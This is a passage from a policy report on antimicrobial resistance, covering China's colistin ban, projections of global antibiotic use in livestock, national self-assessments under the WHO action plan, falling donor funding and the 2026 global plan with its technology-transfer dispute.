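The decline was uneven across China. CIDRAP reports that colistin resistance did not fall in chickens in five provinces and rose in people in 12 provinces. The researchers suggested that the continued use of colistin to treat animals and its growing use in hospitals might be responsible. They also warned that related genes such as *mcr-3.1*, which burden bacteria less, could replace *mcr-1*.

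Poultry bacteria collected over a longer period show a much smaller fall. *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector* pooled published data on *E. coli* from Chinese poultry and found *mcr-1* in about 19% of samples up to 2016 and 12% between 2017 and May 2023. The pooled studies covered different farms and used different methods, so the two percentages are less comparable than those from a single survey. Still, they make it doubtful that the drop in chickens from 18.1% to 5.0% held everywhere.

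Linked resistance genes probably help *mcr-1* survive, just as they helped sulphonamide resistance survive in Britain. *Carriage and Transmission of mcr-1 in Salmonella Typhimurium* examined 5,354 *Salmonella* samples from patients with diarrhoea in Guangdong. The gene first appeared in 2012, spread quickly from 2013 to 2016 and declined sharply from 2017. It persisted mainly on one family of plasmids, in a lineage of *Salmonella* that also carries resistance to other important drugs.

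Similarly, *Longitudinal Monitoring Reveals Persistence of Colistin-Resistant Escherichia coli on a Pig Farm* found that *mcr* genes declined gradually on a Thai farm but were still present three and a half years after the farm stopped using colistin. Withdrawing one drug also does little to reduce resistance to others, as *Withdrawal of Colistin Reduces Incidence of mcr-1-Harboring IncX4-Type Plasmids* found on a Chinese farm.

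### Why China acted quickly

China's agriculture ministry could withdraw a veterinary drug after its own safety review. It used this power in September 2015, two months before the *mcr-1* paper, to ban four fluoroquinolones in food animals, according to 3tres3's *China will ban the use of several antibiotics in livestock* (2015). The FDA, also a single authority, took almost five years to ban fluoroquinolones in American poultry alone, because Bayer could demand a hearing. China's speed therefore owes more to its shorter procedure than to having a single authority.

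The warning was also unusually clear, because scientists could identify one gene, follow it from pigs to patients and link it to one drug. Other governments received the same warning but took longer to act. Japan stopped the use of colistin as a feed additive in July 2018 (Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, *飼料添加物「硫酸コリスチン」の指定取り消しについて*, 2018), and India acted a year later. Chinese officials had an advantage because several of the scientists worked in China and could press the case in person.

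Producers had little to lose from the ban. In 2015 they spent about a dollar on colistin premix for each tonne of pork and poultry that China produced. The extra growth must have been worth more than that to them, but they could switch to another product. IBF reported that antibiotics not used in people would replace colistin, supplemented by traditional Chinese medicines. So at first the ban required farmers to change drugs but let them continue growth promotion.

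China's hospitals had hardly used colistin, so the ministry did not also have to ask doctors to cut back. Regulators did not approve it for patients until early 2017, and Healio's *Researchers warn of mcr-1 spread as China OKs colistin use in humans* (2017) reported that some researchers feared the approval would spread resistance further. With so little earlier hospital use, farms were the obvious source of resistance, which probably clarified the evidence more than it sped up the decision.

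The general ban partly tests these explanations. It removed most of the substitutes and was not prompted by a single discovery, yet the ministry announced it only three years after the colistin decision. This suggests that the ministry's powers mattered more than the special features of colistin, though the exemption for disease prevention also made the ban easier to accept. *China Will Phase Out Antibiotics in Feed in 2020* (Dim Sums, 2020), a blog post on Chinese farming, expressed doubt that officials could enforce the ban and predicted that it would drive more small farmers out of business. *TCM herbs may replace antibiotics to improve animal health* (Xin, Liu and Han, 2020) reported that some livestock companies were still exploring herbal substitutes when the ban took effect.

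### Treatment, exports and bans elsewhere

Chinese vets may still prescribe colistin to treat sick animals and control disease in a herd, so inspectors in China, like those in Europe, have difficulty telling one purpose from another.

The ban also did not stop Chinese companies from selling colistin abroad. Eight of the world's ten largest makers of veterinary colistin were Chinese in 2015, according to market research that Liu and colleagues cite. That year China exported 480 tonnes to the European Union and 700 tonnes to North America. In January 2025, a seller on the trading site ChemNet (2025) was still offering 10,000 tonnes of Chinese-standard colistin premix and advertising its effect on growth. This suggests that sellers still expected to find farms that could use the drug this way, though an advertisement does not prove a sale.

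Within a few years of the discovery of the resistance gene *mcr-1*, researchers had reported it in more than 50 countries, according to the 2026 review *mcr‐Mediated Colistin Resistance in Escherichia coli*. China's ban could not prevent farms elsewhere from selecting for the gene, so the ban's lasting value depends partly on what other governments do.

UKRI lists Brazil among the countries that have banned colistin in animal feed. India went further than China in July 2019, when its health ministry prohibited the manufacture, sale and distribution of colistin for food-producing animals. The ban covered treatment too, so farmers could not keep buying the drug by saying their animals were sick.

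## Rising antibiotic use in livestock outside the strictest jurisdictions

Europe and North America probably account for about a seventh of the antibiotics given to the world's farm animals. Most of the rest goes to animals in Asia and South America, where meat production is growing. Researchers project that total use will rise with the number of animals, although governments report that use per kilogram of animal has recently fallen.

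### Estimating global use

Most governments do not publish how much antibiotic their farmers buy, so global totals come from statistical models. Thomas Van Boeckel and colleagues built the first in 2015, using sales data from 32 countries. For each of these countries, they divided antibiotic sales by the total weight of livestock to get the intensity of use, in milligrams of drug per kilogram of animal. They then used a model to predict intensity in countries without sales data, and multiplied it by the weight of livestock there to estimate use in tonnes. To project use in 2030, they took forecasts of animal numbers and assumed that more pigs and chickens would live on intensive farms, which use more antibiotics.

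*Global Trends in Antimicrobial Use in Food Animals from 2017 to 2030* (Tiseo, Huber and colleagues, 2020) updated the estimate with sales data from 41 countries. *Global trends in antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* (Mulchandani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added sheep and extrapolated from 42 countries to 187 others. It also scaled its results to match regional intensities of antimicrobial use from the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body that collects data from veterinary authorities.

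The newest projection, *The future of antibiotic use in livestock* (Acosta, Tirkaso and colleagues, 2025), comes from a team led by economists at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The team started from WOAH's regional totals for 2019 and assumed that non-reporting countries used antibiotics at their region's average intensity. They projected biomass to 2040 from decades of data on livestock numbers and kept intensity at its 2019 level.

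| Study | Starting estimate (tonnes) | Projection (tonnes) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Boeckel and colleagues | 63,151 (2010) | 105,596 (2030) | 67% |
| Tiseo and colleagues | 93,309 (2017) | 104,079 (2030) | 11.5% |
| Mulchandani and colleagues | 99,502 (2020) | 107,472 (2030) | 8.0% |
| Acosta and colleagues | 110,777 (2019) | 143,481 (2040) | 29.5% |

WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) gives the 2040 figure as 142,481 tonnes. This is probably a misprint, since the plan gives the same percentage increase.

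The later studies had more data and covered more species, so the three-quarters rise in starting estimates over nine years does not show that use grew that much. The method of weighing animals also makes a large difference. Acosta and colleagues estimated 110,777 tonnes for 2019 by giving young and adult animals different weights, but 99,414 tonnes with the older method, which treats every animal as an adult. The gap is about a third as large as the increase they project. Use in their starting year was also unusually low because African swine fever had killed many of Asia's pigs, so part of the projected growth is a recovery.

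Mulchandani and colleagues' estimate of antibiotic use in livestock in 2020 has a 95% confidence interval of about 69,000 to more than 190,000 tonnes. The 8% increase they project is much smaller than that uncertainty.

### Falling use in government reports

Since 2015, WOAH has asked governments each year for data on veterinary antimicrobials, mostly sales and import figures, which it now keeps in its ANIMUSE database. According to WOAH's *Annual Report on Antimicrobial Agents Intended for Use in Animals* (2025), use fell by 5% between 2020 and 2022, from 102 to 97 milligrams per kilogram, in the 85 countries and territories that reported every year. It fell by 23% in Europe and 20% in Africa, but by only 4% in the Americas and 2% in Asia and the Pacific. In the Middle East it rose by 43%, though the countries reporting there had only 17% of the region's animal biomass.

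Of the 157 countries and territories that took part in this round, 112 (71%) said they no longer authorised antibiotics for growth promotion. Another 34 (22%) reported that farmers still used them, and eight listed colistin among the drugs. Farmers may continue using antibiotics after authorisation is withdrawn, especially where shops sell them without a prescription. The share reporting use has barely changed since. In *Stop using antibiotics to fatten livestock* (2026), WOAH's director general, Emmanuelle Soubeyran, cites a November 2026 report in which one in five members still used growth promoters.

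Much of the difference between WOAH's totals and the modelled ones comes from countries missing from WOAH's data. For 2022, WOAH counted 70,648 tonnes in 107 countries and territories that together have 71% of the world's animal biomass. If the other 29% received antibiotics at the same intensity, the world total would be about 99,500 tonnes, close to Mulchandani and colleagues' estimate for 2020.

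The 5% fall is weaker evidence of a lasting decline than it appears. In yearly figures from WOAH (2025), use rose to 107.9 milligrams per kilogram in 2021 before falling to 97, so the result depends heavily on the years compared. In its previous round, WOAH found a 2% increase between 2019 and 2021. The 85 countries and territories also account for only 62% of global animal biomass, and those able to report every year may control antibiotics better than the rest.

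Governments also make mistakes in their reports. In 2024 WOAH reported a 179% increase in antibiotic use in livestock in Africa, which it later traced to faulty data collection in some countries. The corrected figure for 2019 to 2022 is a 52% increase. Outside researchers can rarely find such errors, because WOAH publishes a member's national figures only with its government's permission, and just 39 members had given permission by January 2025.

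A single large country can also dominate the global trend. Mulchandani and colleagues found that China accounted for almost two-thirds of the fall in use that WOAH reported for 2016 to 2018. Chinese use dropped from 44,186 to 29,774 tonnes in that period, then rose to 32,763 tonnes by 2020.

### More animals and more drug per animal

Total antibiotic use equals animal biomass multiplied by intensity, the amount used per kilogram of animal, so it can rise even when intensity falls. Acosta and colleagues project that biomass in Asia and the Pacific will grow by about 1.7% a year, or 3.4% over two years. WOAH reported a 2% fall in intensity there between 2020 and 2022. Together, these figures imply a rise in total use of about 1.3% (1.034 × 0.98 ≈ 1.013). This is only an illustration, because it combines a long-term projection with reports from part of the region. In Europe, where Acosta and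 colleagues expect almost no growth in biomass, a 23% fall in intensity would reduce total use by about the same percentage.

Van Boeckel and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of their projected increase of 42,445 tonnes, or about 28,000 tonnes, to more animals. They attributed the other 14,000 tonnes to the move to intensive farms, which use more drug per animal. Acosta and colleagues held the intensity of antibiotic use constant in every region, so their whole projected increase comes from growth in biomass. Their projection assumes that farming practice stays the same, and actual use would be lower if intensity keeps falling.

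By the study's figures, intensity would have to fall by 23% to keep total use in 2040 at its 2019 level. A 30% cut in intensity would leave use at 100,437 tonnes, only 9% below 2019, and halving intensity would bring it down to 71,741 tonnes. Slower growth in animal numbers would help less. At the low end of the biomass forecast, use in 2040 would be 14% below the main projection but still above the 2019 level. Governments considered a 30% cut in total farm use for their 2024 UN declaration but dropped it.

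### Countries, species and hotspots

About four-fifths of the growth that Acosta and colleagues project would take place in Asia and the Pacific.

| Region | Projected use in 2040 (tonnes) | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 92,687 | +41.1% |
| South America | 27,197 | +19.6% |
| Africa | 8,173 | +40.8% |
| North America | 7,922 | −3.1% |
| Europe | 7,501 | +0.6% |

Mulchandani and colleagues estimated that China, Brazil, India, the United States and Australia used 58% of the world's veterinary antimicrobials in 2020, with China alone using a third. They relied on a model for Australia because the country had published no figures since 2010, so its place on this list is doubtful. They expected the fastest growth in Pakistan, where use would rise by 44% to 3,143 tonnes by 2030.

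In a separate calculation by species, Acosta and colleagues projected that pigs would account for about a third of use in 2040, the largest share, and cattle for a quarter. They expected farmed fish to receive more than three times as much as chickens. The estimate for fish may be too high, since WOAH found that farmed fish and other aquatic animals received 21 milligrams per kilogram, less than a quarter of the rate for land animals.

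Estimates of average antibiotic use in chickens worldwide fell from 148 milligrams per kilogram in 2010 to 35 in 2020. Mulchandani and colleagues suggest that some producers switched to ionophores, which most countries leave out of their statistics. On British poultry farms, use of medically important antibiotics fell from 94 to 14 tonnes between 2013 and 2017, while use of ionophores rose from 209 to 281 tonnes. Doctors do not use ionophores, so the switch still benefits human medicine, but statistics that omit them exaggerate how far farmers reduced their reliance on drugs.

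Van Boeckel and colleagues mapped resistance itself in 2019. They collected 901 surveys of common bacteria in animals and food from low- and middle-income countries, and used a model to estimate resistance between survey sites. For each survey, they calculated the share of tested drugs that failed against more than half the bacteria. Between 2000 and 2018, this share rose from 15% to 41% in chickens and from 13% to 34% in pigs. The largest hotspots were in China and India, and resistance was emerging in parts of Brazil and Kenya.

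Kenya is surprising because less than 1% of the antibiotic-use hotspots that Mulchandani and colleagues identified were in Africa, and none were in Kenya. Resistant bacteria may have arrived from elsewhere, or farmers may use more antibiotics than modelled. Both maps are least reliable where few people have taken samples or recorded sales.

### Whether strict rules moved production abroad

A strict rule in one country may push farming into countries with weaker rules, which economists call leakage. This is plausible for meat because large companies can choose where to build farms and can ship feed, animals and meat across borders. If leakage were driving the growth in antibiotic use, meat production should fall in strict countries, their meat imports should rise, and antibiotic use should grow fastest on the farms that supply them.

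Rising demand for meat fits the evidence better than leakage, the shift of production to countries with looser rules. Only about a tenth of the world's meat crosses a border, so exports cannot explain most of the growth. *Antimicrobial uses for livestock production in developing countries* cites projections that use would roughly triple by 2030 in Myanmar and Indonesia and more than double in Nigeria, Peru and Vietnam, and attributes this to people eating more meat. These countries mostly feed their own populations. The EU exports far more pork than it imports, and China has been one of its main customers, which is the opposite of the trade pattern leakage would produce.

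European farmers also had little reason to move production abroad. Giving up growth promoters raised the cost of producing a pig in Denmark by only about 1%, which would rarely justify building a farm on another continent. The EU's 2022 limits on preventive use require more of farmers and could give them more reason to move.

Leakage is most likely in Brazil, the largest exporter of beef and poultry, whose government was not publishing figures on farm antibiotics when Mulchandani and colleagues did their study. Brazilian producers compete directly with European ones, and since September 2026 the EU has required foreign suppliers to stop using antibiotic growth promoters. But even if strict rules abroad caused all of South America's projected growth in farm antibiotic use, they would explain only about a seventh of the global increase.

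Trade can also encourage countries to use fewer antibiotics in livestock. Soubeyran reports that use in Thai livestock more than halved between 2017 and 2019. The government put feed mills under veterinary supervision, and farms could earn voluntary certificates that helped them sell abroad. Even so, Mulchandani and colleagues estimated that Thailand's use in 2020 was the highest in the world, at 338 milligrams per kilogram, compared with 4 in Norway.

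A proper test of whether leakage or local demand explains the rise would need each country's antibiotic use by species over many years, matched with records of where the meat was sold. If leakage is the cause, exports from countries with weak rules to strict markets should rise after each new restriction, and faster than their exports elsewhere. Drug use should also grow most on the farms that serve those markets. If demand is the cause, drug use should follow local incomes and meat consumption, regardless of European rules. Mulchandani and colleagues note that nobody can trace antibiotics through trade without national data, and six of the ten largest meat producers (Brazil, Russia, Mexico, Argentina, India and Vietnam) published none.

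### The case for a treaty and the position of smallholders

Even if farms do not relocate, governments have a reason to act together because resistant bacteria cross borders. Supporters of a treaty argue that many producers would accept limits on antibiotics if their competitors faced the same limits. The treaty would take effect only after enough countries had joined, so no government would have to impose the costs alone. Its trade rules would prevent countries outside the treaty from gaining a price advantage.

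Members would share a limit on antibiotic use, perhaps near the 50 milligrams per kilogram once estimated for Danish pig farming, and each would decide how to meet it. A government could cap sales, require prescriptions or tax antibiotics. A tax would give the government a financial reason to enforce the policy, and the revenue could pay for vaccination. Rich members would help poorer ones with money and technology.

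This plan treats farm antibiotics largely as a stag hunt, in which countries will cooperate if they are confident that others will too. If the problem is closer to a commons dilemma, in which each country gains by cheating even when others comply, the treaty would also need penalties, and members could not apply them fairly while most countries keep their data confidential. Denmark stopped using antibiotics as growth promoters at little cost, which suggests that the temptation to cheat may be modest, at least for well-equipped farms.

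*Community engagement strategies for antimicrobial resistance control and interventions*, a 2026 review, warns against copying rich countries' rules in poorer ones without adapting them. Many small farmers use antibiotics because they cannot afford vaccines, a vet or hygiene measures. If they suddenly have to stop, they may lose animals, leaving their families poorer and worse fed. Even in Sweden, where farmers had access to vets, more piglets died at first after the 1986 ban.

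This objection is much stronger against limits on treatment and disease prevention than against a ban on growth promotion on large commercial farms, which can pay for vaccines and veterinary care. Soubeyran says that antibiotic use is nearly 50% higher in countries where farmers still use growth promoters than in those that have phased them out. Some of that gap probably reflects poorer animal health and weaker veterinary services, which a ban would not fix. A treaty could therefore end growth promotion first, and tighten limits on preventive use in poorer countries only as vaccines and veterinary care reach their farmers.

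## The WHO Global Action Plan, national plans and the funding gap

Governments have never agreed on a treaty to limit antibiotic use. The closest they have come is a global plan that WHO's member states adopted in 2015 and replaced in 2026. Almost every country has written an accompanying national plan, but in 2024 only one in ten reported having money for it in the national budget.

### The 2015 plan

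In May 2015, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted WHO's *Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2015). The plan sets five objectives and suggests how to measure progress on each.

| Objective | Suggested measure |
|---|---|
| Improve awareness and understanding of resistance | Lower antibiotic use in people and food production |
| Strengthen knowledge through surveillance and research | Lower prevalence of resistance |
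| Reduce infections through sanitation, hygiene and prevention | Fewer preventable infections, especially resistant ones in health facilities |
| Optimise the use of antimicrobials in people and animals | Lower use in people and food production, and for purposes other than health |
| Make the economic case for investment, and invest more in new drugs, tests and vaccines | More sustained investment for all countries |

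WHO called these measures "potential" and attached no numbers or dates to them. The only clear deadline was for governments to have national plans in place within two years. Governments could choose their own priorities, and WHO promised to monitor them flexibly because they were starting from different positions.

The World Health Assembly's resolution *Global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2015) "urges" governments to carry out the plan but creates no legal duty to do so. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt binding treaties by a two-thirds vote, as it did on tobacco in 2003, but the Assembly did not use that power for antibiotics. The resolution also gave countries no money. Governments had to find it at home or from donors, while WHO looked for ways to raise the investment that developing countries needed.

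A voluntary plan was easier to agree on, and it did not hold poor countries to standards they couldn't afford. But WHO had already published a global strategy in 2001, and in 2015 it acknowledged that a lack of economic evidence had hindered that effort. The new plan called for the missing economic studies and again left governments to decide how much to spend.

### How governments grade themselves

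The main check on national plans is the Tracking AMR Country Self-assessment Survey (TrACSS), in which governments have graded their own progress every year since 2017. WHO runs the survey with FAO, WOAH and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Officials responsible for AMR in each sector, such as health, farming and the environment, fill it in, and since 2024 they have used a shared online form.

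Many of the answers are grades from A to E. A and B stand for limited capacity, according to FAO, UNEP, WHO and WOAH's *Global Database for Tracking Antimicrobial Resistance (AMR) Country Self-Assessment Survey (TrACSS)*. On infection prevention in health care, for example, a country gets an A if it has no national programme, a B or C if its programme reaches only some health facilities, and a D or E if its programme is nationwide.

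The agencies publish the answers. Anyone can look up a country's profile, follow its grades over time and compare it with other countries, according to WOAH's *2025 edition of global survey to track antimicrobial resistance launches* (2025). WOAH's own database on antibiotic use in animals is much less open.

*Stakeholders finalize Nepal's 2026 AMR self-assessment survey responses* (2026) describes a one-day workshop that helped Nepal complete its survey. More than 30 people from the health, animal, food and environment sectors reviewed the country's progress and its answers from the year before. The health ministry and WHO then submitted the new answers together. A mixed group can challenge a ministry that exaggerates, but one day leaves little time to check records, and some of those present probably run the programmes they are grading. Some countries may not even hold a meeting, since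 one of the TrACSS questions is whether the sectors met to discuss their answers before submitting them.

### From a written plan to a budget

In the 2026 survey round, 183 countries responded, and 173 of them had a national plan, compared with 79 in 2017. WHO found that only 22%, or about 40 countries, reported both the necessary funding and full implementation.

Most countries already have a national action plan, so the number of plans cannot grow much further. In 2024, 170 countries reported having one, according to WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH's *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2025), and the agencies' internal records put the actual number at 178. Funding is harder to judge because the published figures appear to conflict. In 2024, 29% of countries had costed and budgeted their plans, but only 10% had dedicated domestic funding.

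Both figures come from one question in the 2024 survey. Its grades rise from having a plan, to implementing it, to costing, budgeting and monitoring it, to providing for it in the national budget. A health ministry can therefore cost and budget its plan before the finance ministry has set aside any money. The table shows the share of countries at each stage by income group, with a separate question on infection prevention for comparison.

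| 2024 | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low income | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a plan | 87% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 91% |
| Is implementing it | 68% | 61% | 72% | 69% | 67% |
| Has costed and budgeted it, and monitors progress | 34% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 29% |
| Provides for it in the national budget | 26% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Runs an infection prevention programme nationwide | 63% | 39% | 21% | 12% | 39% |

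Low-income countries were the most likely to have a plan and to have costed it, but none had provided for it in the national budget. One likely reason is that donors help governments write and cost these plans, and want to see the finished plan before they fund anything. HGPI's *AMR Policy Update #6* (2026), from a Japanese think tank, attributes the 10% figure to low- and middle-income countries, which overstates how many of them had budgeted for their plans. Of the 18 countries behind the figure, 16 were high-income and two were upper-middle-income.

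A government without a budget line for its plan may still be spending money on AMR. Hospitals usually pay infection control staff from their ordinary budgets, which helps explain why most high-income countries have no separate line either. Two-thirds of countries said they were implementing their plans, so the agencies assume many used other funds. They also advise governments to fund the most important activities from each sector's regular budget. If governments do that, the 10% figure might stay low even as spending rises.

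The 22% from 2026 requires both enough money and full implementation, and WHO did not restrict it to domestic money. The agencies also changed the questionnaire substantially in 2025. Comparing the 22% with the earlier 10% or 29% therefore doesn't show whether funding rose or fell. In 2024, governments set a UN target for at least 60% of countries to have funded plans by 2030. All three figures are far below that target, but governments could dispute the size of the gap until they agree on what "funded" means.

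### Checking the grades

Officials have reasons to grade their own country generously, since the results are public and a poor grade looks bad beside a neighbour's. But a government seeking aid may benefit from a low grade, because weak laboratories strengthen its case for a grant. Once it has spent the grant, both the government and the donor would prefer a higher grade. Officials may also become stricter as they learn what a good surveillance system requires. Few governments have a strong reason to lie, because a bad grade carries no penalty. But grades can be too high or too low, so lowering them all by the same amount would not correct them.

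WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH acknowledge that the survey may suffer from reporting bias and uneven national data. Changes in who responds can also distort the trends. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of WHO members that reported no working body to coordinate their ministries rose from 44% to 52%, probably because countries with weak coordination had started to respond. The share that gave no answer fell from 14% to 4% in the same period, and the share with a working body rose slightly, from 42% to 44%.

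Other records support some of what countries report about themselves. In 2024, 100 countries reported a standardised national system for tracking resistance in people, and 104 had sent resistance data to WHO's global surveillance database, GLASS, at least once between 2021 and 2023. The records match less well for antibiotic use. Ninety-two countries said they monitored sales for human use, but only 74 had sent WHO any data on use, so at least 18 either did not share their figures with WHO or had overstated what they collect.

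Some answers may be accurate but reveal little, because the survey is better at recording whether a rule exists than whether pharmacies obey it. In 2024, 92% of responding countries had laws on the prescription and sale of antimicrobials for people. When WHO wrote the 2015 plan, people in most countries could buy antibiotics without a prescription, often despite such laws.

Outside experts sometimes check a country's claims in person. In a joint external evaluation, a visiting team examines how well a country can prevent and handle health emergencies, reviews the evidence with local officials and agrees on scores, including for AMR. These visits are voluntary and usually years apart, so they cannot replace an annual survey, but they could show which countries tend to grade themselves too high or too low.

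*Global policy responses to antimicrobial resistance, 2021–22* (Patel, Moghaddam and Ranganathan, 2025) analysed national plans from 161 countries and territories. It used 54 indicators to score each one from 0 to 100, according to AMR Insights' summary of the same title (2025). Norway scored 100 and Djibouti 0, and places with higher scores had fewer deaths and less illness from resistance. But rich countries tend to have both better plans and better hospitals, so the correlation doesn't show that the plans saved lives. The United Kingdom was among the countries with stronger governance, yet resistant bloodstream infections in England have risen since 2019.

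The most direct test would be whether resistance falls. WHO estimates that in 2023, 44.8% of *E. coli* bloodstream infections worldwide were resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, a group of common hospital antibiotics, with 19.9% resistant in its European region and 70.7% in its African region. The global estimate's 95% confidence interval is 39.3% to 50.4%, so an improvement of two or three percentage points would be hard to detect. Reliable estimates also require laboratories in the countries least able to afford such facilities.

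### Falling aid for surveillance

For about a decade, many of those laboratories had help from Britain's Fleming Fund, a major aid programme for AMR surveillance. In 2023 the British government promised the fund £210 million over three years to equip laboratories and train staff in up to 25 countries in Africa and Asia. In July 2025 it announced that it would end the fund, after deciding earlier that year to cut overseas aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The fund's results are also difficult to evaluate. Drake (2026) set out to assess them independently but used TrACSS, and so relied on the recipients' own grades.

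The United States cut far more aid overall. In 2025 it cancelled more than four-fifths of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, and in January 2026 it left WHO, where it had been the largest donor. The loss to AMR work is hard to quantify because much of this money paid for laboratories, clean water and infection control within broader health programmes. Nigeria's delegate told the World Health Assembly in May 2026 that aid from all donors had fallen by about 23% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*.

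The international fund meant specifically for national AMR plans is too small to make up the difference. The AMR Multi-Partner Trust Fund, founded in 2019, received US$3.99 million in 2025, according to WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH's *Antimicrobial Resistance Multi-Partner Trust Fund* (2026).

| Donor | Received in 2025 | Due in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $1.69 million | – |
| Sweden | $1.57 million | $0.53 million |
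| United Kingdom | $0.72 million | $2.46 million |
| European Union | – | $0.58 million |
| Total | $3.99 million | $3.57 million |

Britain had promised the Fleming Fund an average of £70 million a year. Governments aim to raise $100 million for the trust fund by 2030, but at the 2025 rate it would collect only about $20 million from 2026 to 2030. Some of the British money also goes towards setting up an international scientific panel instead of supporting countries directly.

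The trust fund supported projects in six countries in 2025, chose ten more to start in 2026, and aims to reach more than 40 by 2030. Small grants can still be useful. In Zimbabwe, the fund helped the medicines regulator test 309 samples of veterinary medicines, and 39% failed. In Bangladesh, it supported a national system for tracking antibiotic use. The agencies also credit the fund with helping Bangladesh, Mongolia and Zimbabwe win larger grants from the Pandemic Fund, which donors set up in 2022 to prepare countries for outbreaks. Bangladesh later got money from the Fleming Fund as well, but such seed money works only while other donors are willing to add to it.

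The damage to surveillance will probably appear gradually. When a grant ends, a laboratory keeps its equipment but still needs chemicals, repairs and trained staff. The share of low-income countries reporting a standardised system for tracking resistance in people rose from about a third in 2022 to 46% in 2024, while British funding continued. In 2026, just over half of all countries reported systems to track resistance and antibiotic use, so the survey shows no collapse so far. But a country can keep its grade for having a national system even if its laboratories test fewer samples.

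The loss may show up sooner in the number of test results that countries send to GLASS. Reports of bloodstream infections grew by an average of 22.7% a year between 2016 and 2024. If that growth reverses, estimates of resistance will become less certain in the places where they are already weakest. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn warned of dependence on donors in Pakistan, where surveillance data remained incomplete and the government had still not published its revised national plan. It argued that donors can help build a surveillance system but only steady local funding can sustain it.

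### The plan for 2026 to 2036

The World Health Assembly adopted a new global plan on 23 May 2026 (WHO, *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2026). It keeps much of the 2015 plan's structure and adds a sixth objective, on governance, financing and accountability. Unlike the 2015 plan, it has a numerical goal with a deadline, which is a 10% cut in deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 2030. This goal comes from the 2024 UN declaration.

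The new plan is no more binding than the old one and comes with no dedicated money. In the text that WHO put to the Assembly, governments "should" increase domestic funding, and development partners should help them obtain money from sources such as the Pandemic Fund and the Green Climate Fund. WHO's director-general will report on progress in 2027, 2029 and 2031. The text also recommends independent monitoring and joint external evaluations to supplement TrACSS, but does not require governments to accept them. Thailand's delegate still saw value in a lasting global framework, because national attention to AMR comes and goes with changes of government.

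The new plan gives prevention a larger place than the 2015 plan did, and covers vaccination, clean water, farm hygiene and pollution from drug factories. Health Policy Watch describes this as a turn away from developing new drugs and towards preventing infections, but the change is mostly one of emphasis. "Prevention first" was already one of the 2015 plan's guiding principles, and WHO described hygiene and sanitation then as a "best buy". Only one of that plan's five objectives dealt with investment in new products, and it included vaccines and tests as well as drugs.

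The emphasis on prevention makes sense because avoiding an infection benefits the patient whether or not the bacteria are resistant, and it reduces antibiotic use without asking doctors to withhold treatment. Prevention is also easier for governments to support than limits on farmers and drug companies. But water systems and vaccination cost much more than writing rules, so a lack of money does more damage to a plan that relies on prevention.

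The wording on growth promoters became somewhat stricter. The 2015 plan recommended phasing them out "in the absence of risk analysis", which allowed a government to keep them if it had assessed the risk. The 2026 plan drops that condition but sets no deadline. It recommends phasing out all antimicrobials for growth promotion, starting with those that WHO classes as medically important, a step the United States has already taken. The plan recommends only that preventive use be "prudent and responsible".

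WOAH is also preparing a veterinary version of WHO's AWaRe groups, which could help governments see whether farms are switching to the drugs that matter most. Health Policy Watch reports that agricultural companies and vets have strongly resisted WOAH's efforts to obtain more open data and tighten its guidance.

### The dispute over technology transfer

WHO's Executive Board, a smaller body that prepares the Assembly's decisions, had been due to approve the draft plan in February 2026. According to Health Policy Watch's *Intellectual Property Dispute Stalls WHO Decision on Global AMR Strategy*, it postponed the decision because of the phrase "voluntary and mutually agreed", which the draft used to describe the terms for technology transfer. In technology transfer, a company shares its patents, data or manufacturing methods with producers elsewhere, usually in developing countries.

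Brazil argued that the phrase "mutually agreed terms" would keep developing countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Under a 1995 World Trade Organization agreement, a government may in some circumstances issue a compulsory licence, which lets a local manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent. Colombia and Indonesia feared that the plan would weaken their power to demand local production, and South Africa also opposed the wording. Britain and Japan, however, wanted to adopt the draft without delay. Spain, speaking for the EU, said that mutually agreed terms gave companies a reason to innovate. Switzerland called the plan a technical document that experts had already shaped.

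Nepal and Ethiopia broke the deadlock by proposing to reopen only the sentences on technology transfer. The final text promotes the transfer of AMR-related technologies "respecting international and national rules", without the word "voluntary". Knowledge Ecology International, which had campaigned against the original phrase, declared victory. Britain and Germany accepted the new wording but told the Assembly that they still understood it to mean voluntary transfer. Colombia's delegate said that voluntary mechanisms alone could not deal with a threat like AMR, although the whole plan is voluntary.

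The talks ended in time for the May Assembly, so they did not make the plan late. A non-binding plan could not have taken away rights that governments hold under trade law, so the phrase mattered mainly as a precedent. The same governments are divided over technology transfer in an unfinished part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which will bind the countries that ratify it. They cannot begin ratification until they settle that part.

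The dispute matters less for most of the antibiotics that patients in poor countries lack today, because their patents have expired. It could affect access to newer antibiotics, tests and vaccines, but a compulsory licence gives a manufacturer only the legal right to copy a product. The manufacturer may still need the original company's help to learn how to make it.

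## Coordination among the four international agencies

The 2026 global plan needs approval from four governing bodies. The 183 members of the animal health organisation WOAH adopted it on 21 May, two days before WHO's members did (WOAH, 2026). FAO and UNEP were still going through their own procedures at that point.

No agency could govern AMR alone, because each deals with only part of the problem. Suppose a farmer gives colistin to pigs. WOAH sets standards for the veterinary use of the drug, and FAO deals with the farm and the pork. UNEP deals with the manure that washes into a river, and WHO with the patient who later needs colistin. Each agency also answers to different national officials.

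| Agency | Field | Main work on AMR | Usual national representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Human health | Treatment guidelines, drug classifications, data on resistant infections | Health ministries |
| FAO | Food and agriculture | Advice on farming with fewer drugs, food standards (with WHO) | Agriculture ministries |
| WOAH | Animal health | Veterinary standards, data on drug use in animals | Chief veterinary officers |
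| UNEP | Environment | Research and advice on pollution from sewage, farms and drug factories | Environment ministries |

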